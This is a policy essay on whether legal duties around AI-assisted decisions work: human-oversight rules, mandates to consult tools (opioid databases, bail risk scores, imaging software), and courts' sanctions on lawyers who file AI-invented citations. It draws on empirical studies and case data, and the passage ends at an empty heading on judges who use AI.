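In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not filter out the unfair advice. Their own biases also affected their choices.

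Green would move the burden of proof from the official to the institution. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. This would have forced Poland's labour ministry to test whether clerks could and would correct a profile before relying on them to do so.

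### Product design and records

Defenders of oversight laws can accept most of this evidence and still think the laws worthwhile, because the duties may help even if nobody pays closer attention. A provider that must design its system so that people can oversee it has to decide what the overseer sees first, how much evidence appears beside the advice and how many clicks an override takes. In the knee-scan study, withholding some of the AI's diagnoses produced a simulated gain that did not depend on any reader becoming more vigilant. Article 14 gives an authority grounds to ask a provider why it chose a worse design, although it does not require this one.

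Record-keeping requirements may matter as much as oversight requirements. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must generate logs, and providers must document how accurate they expect their systems to be, including for specific groups of people. If an authority found that hundreds of refusals had each been approved within four seconds, it would have a case against the deployer without having to prove what the reviewers were thinking. That risk might lead deployers to reduce caseloads or change the review screen in advance. This is the most promising way for the Act to affect everyday decisions, although there will be no direct evidence of its effect until after December 2027.

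The records have gaps, however. A time stamp can show that someone could not have read a file, but not that someone who kept it open for ten minutes did read it. A system's automatic logs also need not include what the overseer thought before she saw the advice, which is what an expert would most need to know. Deployers may delete logs after six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires them to be kept longer, so if a claimant wins an appeal two years later, the record of how the caseworker reached her decision may already be gone.

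## Rules that tell professionals when they must consult a tool

A consultation mandate requires professionals to consult a tool. It could, for example, require a GP to ask an AI tool whether an antibiotic is safe with warfarin. Human oversight laws don't require this, because they apply only to AI advice that a professional already has. Legislators usually adopt a consultation mandate because they think the tool would improve decisions and too few professionals use it.

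The best evidence on mandatory consultation comes from three American schemes, none of which involved current AI. Many states require doctors to check a database before prescribing opioids. Kentucky made a statistical risk score mandatory in bail decisions. Congress ordered doctors to consult rule-based software before requesting scans for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people.

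What happened in these schemes depended largely on time, habit and fear of blame, so much of it should carry over to AI advice, though some will not. A prescription database holds facts that a doctor cannot easily get elsewhere, whereas an AI system often gives a judgement on facts she already has. That judgement may be wrong, and it may change with the wording of the question or the next version of the model. Asking an AI system also takes seconds, while logging in to a state database can take minutes, and that delay accounts for much of what the opioid laws achieved.

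### Checking a database before prescribing opioids

Nearly every American state runs a prescription drug monitoring program, an electronic record of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. A doctor who looks up a patient with back pain may find that he has filled opioid prescriptions from five other doctors since the spring. She can then refuse to prescribe him more or offer him treatment for addiction.

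Most states at first let doctors decide whether to check the prescription drug monitoring database, and few did. In Florida, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login in the first year, according to *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017). Rhode Island officials estimated that doctors consulted the database for only 10% of prescriptions. When New York made checks compulsory in 2013, the number of registered users grew fourteenfold, and daily queries rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

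Buchmueller and Carey used Medicare drug claims from 2007 to 2013 to measure the checks' effect. Databases that doctors could consult but didn't have to had no effect on signs of opioid misuse. In the ten states that required checks, the share of patients with prescriptions from five or more prescribers fell by 8% relative to other states, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%.

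The ten laws differed in when they required a check. Louisiana's covered only pain clinics, and Oklahoma's only methadone. In Nevada, Delaware and Ohio, doctors had to check only if they had reason to believe the patient wanted the drug for a nonmedical reason. Kentucky, New York and three other states required a check in every setting, whether or not the doctor was suspicious. These broad laws did the most to reduce excessive quantities.

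A doctor who suspects a patient is already inclined to refuse him, so a check adds most when the patient raises no suspicion. A rule that required caseworkers to consult AI only when in doubt would have the same weakness as Ohio's law, because it would miss the claims on which they are confident but wrong.

Buchmueller and Carey found no statistically significant fall in opioid poisonings under the mandates. Patients in states with mandates also became more likely to get opioids from prescribers in other states, so some of the people legislators wanted to catch probably went to those prescribers instead.

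### Hassle and information

A mandate like this can reduce prescribing in two ways. The doctor may see something in the database that changes her mind, or she may decide that the prescription isn't worth the trouble of logging in. In the second case, she has not relied on the database at all.

Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, separated these effects in Kentucky, where doctors have had to check the state's database before prescribing most opioids since July 2012. Within a few months, the law raised the share of licensed prescribers with an account from about 33% to nearly 95%. Monthly queries rose from under 100,000 to over 350,000 as soon as it took effect.

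Alpert and her colleagues compared Kentucky with 34 states that had no mandate, using insurance claims for 16 million emergency department visits by adults under 65. Emergency departments suit the question well because patients there can't pick a doctor known for prescribing opioids freely, and the doctor seldom knows their history.

The method compares patients who had filled no opioid prescription in the previous six months with patients who had. The database contains nothing about the first group that should make a doctor refuse, so if prescribing to them falls anyway, the likely cause is hassle. For the second group, both hassle and information can reduce prescribing. Subtracting the first group's fall from the second group's gives the effect of information, provided that hassle deters doctors equally from prescribing to both groups when the diagnoses are similar.

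The share of visits that led to an opioid prescription fell by 1.5 percentage points among patients without a recent prescription and by 3.5 points among patients with one. The difference, 1.9 points before rounding, is the effect of information. Patients with a recent prescription made up 38% of visits, and prescribing fell by 2.3 points overall, from a base of 26%. The share of the fall due to information is therefore

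(0.38 × 1.9) / 2.3 ≈ 31%

Hassle accounts for the other 69%.

These percentages are uncertain. When Alpert and colleagues combined separate estimates for different kinds of diagnosis, the split was about half and half. Some of the effect they attribute to hassle may also come from doctors' awareness that the state was watching. Even after going to the trouble of checking, doctors wrote prescriptions about 5% shorter for patients without recent opioids, though a change in which patients received opioids could also explain this. Prescribing in Kentucky was also falling before the mandate, and allowing for that trend roughly halves the estimated effect.

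Even so, the hassle seems to have improved prescribing. Prescribing fell by 6 percentage points, from a base of 38%, for back pain, headaches and sprains, which usually do not justify an opioid. It did not fall by a statistically significant amount for fractures and kidney stones, which usually do. Doctors apparently took the trouble to check when they thought the patient needed the drug. Alpert and colleagues estimate that removing the hassle entirely could raise prescribing for conditions that usually do not justify an opioid by at least 2.8 percentage points. They had no measure of pain, so they could not tell whether some patients suffered more.

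Buchmueller, Carey and Meille studied the Kentucky database's own records in 2020 and, as Alpert and colleagues report, found that some doctors who rarely prescribed opioids stopped altogether after the mandate. They attribute this to the effort of registering with the database and using it. For a doctor who writes three opioid prescriptions a year, learning a new system may not be worthwhile, even if all three patients need the drug.

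A mandate to consult AI would keep the effect of information but lose most of the effect of hassle, because AI takes so little time to consult. A legislator who hoped to repeat Kentucky's result might get only a third to a half of it. In Kentucky, too many patients were getting opioids, so almost anything that discouraged prescribing, including hassle, was likely to do some good. But nobody knows in advance whether a benefits office should grant more claims or fewer. If caseworkers had to consult a slow tool only before granting a claim, the hassle might lead them to refuse people who qualify.

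### Risk scores in bail decisions

Kentucky's bail law is closer to AI advice because judges received a recommendation as well as information. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that dozens of jurisdictions and at least six whole states used risk scores before trial, and at least 28 states used them in sentencing. Most of these tools are simple statistical models or checklists.

In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed each arrested defendant and added up points for yes-or-no questions, mostly about their criminal record. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer phoned a judge and reported the charge and whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge set bail in a few minutes. From June 2011, state law required judges to consider the risk assessment in this decision and recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.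 A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Megan Stevenson evaluated the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. The extra releases also led to more missed court dates and more crimes by defendants awaiting trial.

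Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, asked why judges had changed their decisions. Judges had already been hearing the risk levels before the law took effect, and officers kept calculating them in the same way. The law added a recommendation only for defendants with fewer than 14 points, so Albright could compare defendants on either side of that line, before and after the law, across about 131,000 initial bail decisions. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without a money condition by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half.

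The judges had learned nothing new about anyone's risk, so better information cannot explain the change. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a visible mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she can reply that she followed the legislature's recommendation. If she releases him against a recommendation, people will blame her more than if there had been none. An AI recommendation could affect a doctor or caseworker in the same way, without changing what she believes about the case. A rise in the share of people following advice is therefore poor evidence that they find it persuasive.

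The law still left judges much freedom. About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but only 32% had received lenient bail before the law. A 15-point increase in that share would leave judges departing from the recommendation in roughly half of cases. Albright found that Black defendants gained less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

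### Virginia's sentencing tool

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just inside the cut-off for diversion with those just outside it. Those just inside were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so judges were clearly paying some attention to the score.

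But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders for whom the guidelines recommended diversion, and they appeared to use the score less as the years passed. Stevenson and Doleac found no net change in incarceration of nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence of less reoffending. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, surveyed Virginia's judges and found that some ignored the tool or did not know about it, and that they had received almost no training in using it.

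The judges' departures from the recommendations may not have been under-reliance. Judges were particularly lenient with young offenders, who had high scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so the judges were pursuing an aim that the score left out. The score was also weak, and when Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better one, it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison but young offenders would have received longer sentences. Whether the departures were mistakes depends partly on how much those longer sentences matter.

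### Software before a scan

In 2014 Congress passed a law requiring doctors to consult software before ordering an MRI, CT or similar scan, and Medicare was to enforce it through its payments. *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the scheme. The doctor or a member of her staff would enter the case into approved software, which would show whether the order met published criteria for appropriate use, or that no criteria applied. The doctor could still order the scan, but if her orders differed greatly from the criteria, she would eventually need Medicare's approval in advance.

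Medicare had already tried similar software with volunteers in the Medicare Imaging Demonstration of 2011 to 2013. RAND researchers published the results in *JAMA* in 2015, a year after Congress had passed the mandate. The software found no relevant criteria for about two thirds of orders, so it could not rate them. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated inappropriate fell from about 11% to 6%. But clinicians changed or cancelled less than a tenth of the orders rated inappropriate.

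The mandate was stopped by its system for proving that a consultation had taken place. The doctor who ordered the scan had to consult the software, but the radiologist or hospital that performed it had to report the consultation when claiming payment. CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2024) lists 25 billing codes just for identifying the software, and more for details of the consultation. Once the penalties began, Medicare would refuse claims that lacked the right information, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). A radiologist could lose her fee because the ordering doctor had skipped the consultation or forgotten to pass on a code.

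Medicare never imposed those penalties. It accepted voluntary reports from July 2018 and started a testing period without penalties in January 2020, which it extended during the COVID-19 pandemic and then indefinitely. In November 2023, it announced that it would pause the programme and withdraw the regulations from the start of 2024.

The law required the agency to collect consultation reports through claims in real time. In its final rule, which ACR quotes, the agency called this an "insurmountable barrier" because its claims system could not do it. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* (2023), the agency expected to deny an extraordinary number of valid claims, which would delay scans for some patients and prevent others from getting them. The programme was still paused in March 2026.

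Some members of Congress want to revive it. In May 2025 two senators introduced the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act. AuntMinnie's *Bipartisan bill revives Medicare medical imaging oversight* reports that doctors would attest that they had reviewed the criteria, and Medicare would audit them afterwards instead of checking each claim before payment. Under the bill's text, the software would supply data on consultations. AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act* reports that in July 2026 House members included the proposal in a wider bill on doctors' pay.

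ACR (2026), the bill's main backer, cites a projection that the scheme would save Medicare about $2 billion over ten years and patients another $1.5 billion. The new design fixes the problem with claims, but savings that large would also require doctors to cancel scans. In the demonstration, they seldom did so when the software rated an order inappropriate.

### When a mandate can work

The three schemes differed most in how the authorities could tell whether someone had complied.

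| | Kentucky's opioid database | Kentucky's bail score | Medicare's scan software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A prescription for a listed drug | A bail decision | An order for an advanced scan |
| Evidence of consultation | The database logs each query | A court officer reports the risk level by phone | The radiologist enters codes on a claim |
| Tools to choose from | One | One | Many |
| Penalty for not consulting | Discipline by the licensing board | Rarely needed | Medicare refuses to pay for the scan |

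A mandate needs a trigger that someone other than the professional can observe. Pharmacies report each opioid prescription to Kentucky's database, which also records whether the prescriber looked up the patient. Researchers used these records to show that the share of opioid prescriptions preceded by a query rose nearly fivefold after the state mandated queries, so the licensing board could also compare a single doctor's prescriptions with her queries. "A difficult diagnosis" would be a much worse trigger, because only the doctor knows when she finds a diagnosis difficult.

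A reliable log also allows the penalty to be small. Let h be the cost of a consultation to the professional, b the benefit she expects from it, q the chance that the regulator detects a missed consultation, and F the penalty. If she cares only about these costs and benefits, she will consult when

q × F > h − b

Alpert and colleagues cite an estimate that checking the database takes a family doctor 13.5 hours a year, worth $1,664, or about $123 an hour. Suppose a check takes her three minutes, worth about $6, and she expects to learn nothing from it. A $7 penalty is enough to make her check if the regulator detects every missed check, but the penalty has to exceed $6,000 if it detects one in a thousand. Officials would hesitate to impose that much for a three-minute omission, and the doctor might reasonably expect them not to. Medicare set its penalty at the full price of a scan and never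 imposed it.

Having a single tool also helps. Kentucky's doctors had one place to look, whereas Medicare had to approve competing products and track which one each doctor had used. AI makes this harder because there are many products and each may change several times a year. If a rule accepted any of them, a solicitor could comply by asking the cheapest chatbot a vague question. If the rule named one product, the authority would have to keep testing it, and any error in its advice would reach every office in the country at once.

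Some AI mandates could still meet all these conditions. For example, a regulator could require GPs to consult the AI tool built into their prescribing software before prescribing an antibiotic to a patient on warfarin. The software would record both the prescription and the consultation without extra paperwork, and the regulator could begin enforcement with a warning letter. But a rule that lawyers must consult AI on "complex questions" would not make clear when they had to do so, and there would probably be no record of whether they had.

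### Looking at advice and using it

Even a well-designed mandate directly controls only whether people look at the tool's advice. In Kentucky, an officer read the score out to judges, but they still gradually went back to deciding as they had before. In the imaging demonstration, clinicians looked at the software's rating and usually ordered the scan anyway. A doctor can likewise open an AI tool so that the log records it, then prescribe what she had already planned to. This is more likely if she has to consult the tool fifty times a day, because people who see frequent warnings tend to start dismissing them unread, a habit known as alert fatigue.

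Legislators can put more pressure on professionals by adding a recommendation and requiring reasons for departing from it. In Kentucky this had some effect, at least for a while, even though judges could depart with only a few words of explanation. The pressure makes people more likely to accept correct recommendations they would have ignored, but also wrong ones they would have resisted. A stored record of the advice adds to the pressure, since a patient's lawyer may later use it in a negligence claim against a doctor who departed from the advice.

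Whether a mandate is worthwhile depends on who has to consult the tool. In the study of knee scans, AI advice gave each non-specialist a net gain of about 32 correct readings out of 200, but each expert fewer than 3. In departments with both groups, a mandate for only non-specialists would capture most of the benefit and spare experts a consultation that rarely helps them. However, a hospital might find it awkward to tell its doctors which group they belong to.

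### Rules about consulting AI

Legislators have been more willing to restrict professionals' use of AI than to require it. The clearest reported example of a requirement to consult AI comes from China. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese judges had to consult the courts' AI system on every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. That December, however, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance allowing judges to choose whether to use AI and to stop using it at any time.

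Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it. A national rule that forced judges or caseworkers to consult such a system would therefore fit badly with the Act, even if they remained free to reject the advice.

Several recent rules restrict AI consultation in particular kinds of work. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently, detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. Therapists may still ask AI for a treatment plan, but they must review and approve it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada went further the same year. It allows therapists to use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and records, but not in direct patient care.

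In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred judges and staff in its district courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. They may use approved tools for other tasks, but each court must record every use.

Bans like these are harder to enforce than consultation mandates because people who break them benefit from leaving no record. A judge can ask a chatbot on his own phone, and Kerala's record-keeping rule depends on people to report themselves. A doctor who has to consult a database, by contrast, benefits from the log because it proves that she complied.

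Regulators have a better chance of enforcing rules on AI use when someone other than the professional can see that AI is being used. A client knows when a chatbot is conducting the session and can complain, and an employer can check what its own software produced. But if a therapist describes a client's symptoms to a chatbot at home, reads the suggested diagnosis and writes the notes herself, the client and the clinic will see only her notes. A regulator would probably learn that she had used the chatbot only if she told someone, or if a court ordered her to hand over her chat history in an unrelated case.

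## Duties to check AI output, enforced by courts and professional regulators

A duty to verify AI output applies once a professional has that output, whether or not she was required to consult the AI. Law is the best profession for studying this duty because opponents and judges can prove a breach. They can check whether a court decision cited by a lawyer exists, and opposing counsel has a strong incentive to do so.

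The best-known breach came in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that it had invented. When the judge questioned them, they supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin summarises the case in his online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

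### Where the duty comes from

The judge in *Mata* could rely on existing law. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers responsible for what they sign, and their professional rules already required competence and candour towards the court. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) applied such professional rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512. Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence* that the ABA advises lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to check its output as much as the tool and the task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

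This is close to the idea that a check is worth making only when the loss it prevents outweighs the burden of making it. But to follow the advice, a lawyer has to know how often her tool fails at a given task, how badly, and how likely she is to notice. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that there isn't enough evidence on these points for legal AI.

England's leading judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), on two cases involving invented authorities. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* quotes the judges as holding that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The judges added that when a lawyer cites false cases, the court should usually refer her to her regulator.

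In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) followed with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). It tells solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable and supports the argument. Blaming the AI is no defence, and a supervisor who fails to review a junior's work properly may also be in breach. The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing in the year to July 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

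Some American judges also make lawyers disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. New York's court system adopted a model rule, in force since June 2026, that individual judges can choose to apply. Under the rule, anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing certifies that they have carefully reviewed it and independently made sure that it contains no fabricated material. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one.

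Certification adds little to the law, since the signer was already responsible, though it may remind someone to check. A rule that applies only to filings prepared with AI can also miss people who don't think of themselves as using it. The guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a rule from another court that avoids this problem by requiring filers to verify that the authorities exist "and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI.

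### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

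But the quarterly figures have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

Part of the fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Vaquill, a legal data company, recorded 2,184 cases in his database on 12 October, so he added 150 over the next six weeks. Only 117 of all his cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. In Britain the count is still rising. The barrister Matthew Lee, who includes suspected cases, had listed 76 by early September, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 eight weeks later, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

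Most of the people responsible are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's count, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Few entries name the AI tool. Among the 117 lawyer entries that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

### What lawyers pay

Courts ordered the lawyer to pay money in 158 of the 587 cases. The median amount, including fines and opponents' legal costs, was $3,000. Professional sanctions appear in 116 cases. The table shows the range. Its American cases, except *Mata*, come from Vaquill's summaries.

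| Case | What the lawyer did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Stood by invented decisions when challenged | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Noticed the problem, kept quiet and blamed an intern | Suspension, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204 |
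| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Was not forthcoming about the errors | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, England, 2026 | Used false AI-generated citations while defending disciplinary proceedings | Struck off |

Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) describes the English case, which was the tribunal's first involving AI-invented material. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports one of the milder outcomes, in which an American judge fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion.

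Judges in several of these cases punished lawyers for what they did after someone found the mistake. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit mistakes, which helps courts and clients, but it also gives them less reason to check beforehand, because a lawyer who plans to apologise promptly can expect a smaller penalty.

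### Whether the penalty makes checking worthwhile

A penalty adds a term to the checking condition, p × d × L > c, for a lawyer who considers only her own interests. If an error goes through, she bears only a share s of the loss L, but there is also a chance q that the court discovers and punishes the error, which costs her F. Checking pays for her when

p × d × (s × L + q × F) > c

Suppose a lawyer bills $300 an hour and needs 20 minutes to look up the citations in a brief, so the check costs $100. There is a 2% chance that the AI invented one of them, and looking them up would catch it 95% of the time. Suppose also that half of the invented citations that get through end in a court decision, and that she bears none of the client's loss. These numbers are invented, but the penalties need not be. In the database, 27% of American decisions involving a lawyer record a sum, typically $3,000.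 Her expected cost from such awards is therefore

0.02 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000 ≈ $8

That is far below the $100 cost of checking. The average award is probably higher than the median, since a few are very large, but it would have to be about 13 times higher to make checking worth the cost. If every such decision cost the lawyer as much as *Couvrette*, the expected penalty would be about $1,050 and she would certainly check.

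The threat to her licence matters more. About 20% of the decisions record a professional sanction. If a sanction cost her around $49,000 in lost work and reputation, that threat and the awards would together make the check worthwhile. Six months without court work could easily cost that much, but a reprimand might not.

Better detection would let courts deter lawyers with smaller penalties. If a court ran every filing through a citation checker and fined the signer for each invented case, a fine of about $5,300 would be enough in this example, close to what the lawyers in *Mata* paid. The Free Law Project already offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Judges are also pressing lawyers to check their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had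 failed to point out the other side's AI errors, according to an *ABA Journal* article quoted by Currier (2026).

The chance that errors will be noticed may also influence people who never think about fines. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

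A lawyer who believes that her AI tool doesn't invent cases will see no point in checking, however large the fine. Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025), in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, attribute lawyers' failures partly to automation bias and to "verification drift", a slide away from checking. For such lawyers, a widely reported sanction may do more good by showing that the tool can invent cases than by threatening punishment.

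### Why the count cannot show whether sanctions deter

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that sanctions have led lawyers to check AI-generated briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort of checking. That may be true of most lawyers, since more than a million practise in the United States and only a few hundred appear in the database. But the paper infers this behaviour from the existence of penalties and doesn't measure it.

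The rising count doesn't prove the opposite. A case enters the database only if someone uses AI, the AI makes an error, nobody checks the output before filing, someone later notices the error, a judge writes about it and Charlotin hears of it. Several of these steps have become more common. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints cited by Williams, a detector flagged about 1% as containing AI text in 2023 and 18% in 2026. Opponents and judges now know what to look for. Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, so he had to search for earlier ones retrospectively.

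The recent fall is equally ambiguous, because lawyers may be checking more, or AI models may be inventing fewer cases while lawyers check as little as before.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids part of the problem, because both groups use similar AI models but only lawyers can lose a licence. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association in July, gives yearly totals for all American cases in the database. Combined with Vaquill's October count of lawyers, these totals suggest that lawyers were involved in 36% of the cases in 2023, 38% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. If the threat of discipline had made lawyers much more careful over these years, their share should have fallen. The figures therefore show no sign of a strong deterrent effect, though they are rough because the two counts are three months apart, and lawyers may have taken up AI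 faster than the public.

The share of cases that lead to penalties has also fallen. In Langham's figures, 18.5% of the American cases from 2025 led to a monetary sanction and 11% to a disciplinary referral, compared with 9% and 3% of those from the first seven months of 2026. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to sanctions, but a lawyer who read these figures would not conclude that the risk was growing.

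Researchers could measure the error rate in court filings directly, as they have in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers, which found an estimated 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings, comparing courts that punish heavily with courts that don't, would show far more about whether punishment deters errors than the number of people caught does.

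### What a citation check leaves out

Checking that a cited case exists takes a minute or two, but checking that it supports the argument requires reading it. Courts increasingly see mistakes of the second kind. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained more than 200 staff. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed a brief that attributed invented quotations to real cases. When someone pointed this out, he removed only the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

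Omissions are even harder to find. If an AI tool misses the one appeal ruling that decides the issue, its answer gives no sign of the gap. Williams notes that the lawyer can find the missing ruling only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do. A New York judge he cites considers this a major problem with AI-generated filings, which tend to omit the appeal rulings that bind the court.

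A lawyer can also adopt an AI tool's argument without thinking and leave no trace. Suppose the tool suggests defending a claim on the ground that it came too late, and cites six genuine cases. The lawyer reads all six and files the defence. A better lawyer might have seen that the client had a stronger defence on the facts. The court and the SRA would see a competent document. As with the caseworker's files, the record doesn't show whether the lawyer had a view of her own.

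Lawyers who want to avoid punishment therefore have most reason to check what others can easily check, such as whether a cited case exists. These checks are useful because invented cases waste opponents' time and may mislead a judge. But they address a shrinking part of over-reliance as AI models invent fewer cases. The duty also does almost nothing about under-reliance, and nobody has been fined for failing to use an AI tool that would have found a ruling they missed.

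### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, argues that full checking would remove much of the reason for using AI. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, holds that gains in efficiency from AI bring a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Future Ready Lawyer's *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a podcast interview with him, reduces this to a formula:

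net value = time saved − cost of verifying

In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis. He reasons that lawyers must stand by everything they produce, and that mistakes harm clients more as people come to trust AI.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that the paradox was proposed without data on how long checking takes. It argues that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. A commenter replied that searching for an invented case can take a long time because the case doesn't exist, and that lawyers must also worry about what the AI left out.

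Much of the disagreement depends on which checks count as extra work. A research memo might take six hours without AI: three to find the cases, two to read them and one to write. With AI, the lawyer receives a draft in minutes, reads the cited cases for two hours and edits for half an hour. She saves three and a half hours. Reading the cases adds no work, because she would have read them anyway. If she also repeats the three-hour search to check for missed cases, she saves only half an hour. Yuvaraj is therefore roughly right about lawyers who must rule out omissions, but wrong about those who only have to confirm what is on the page.

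The best-known experiment partly supports the critic. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources, or without AI. Both tools raised productivity substantially in most tasks, with statistically significant gains of 34% to 140%. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many invented references as those without AI, while those using o1-preview produced more. However, the students decided for themselves how much to check and had no client or judge to answer to. The experiment shows that AI saves time with ordinary checking, but it did not test how much of that saving would remain after the exhaustive checking that Yuvaraj has in mind.

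Newer tools weaken Yuvaraj's argument further. He relies on a study in which legal research products gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, but the products it tested are now several generations old. As errors become rarer, a lawyer should need to check less, which the ABA's opinion allows. Yuvaraj's conclusion would hold only if the consequences of each mistake grew as fast as mistakes became rarer, and he gives no evidence that they do. Lawyers still can't assume that a legal product is safe. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool offered with the legal research service Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

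### Judges who use AI

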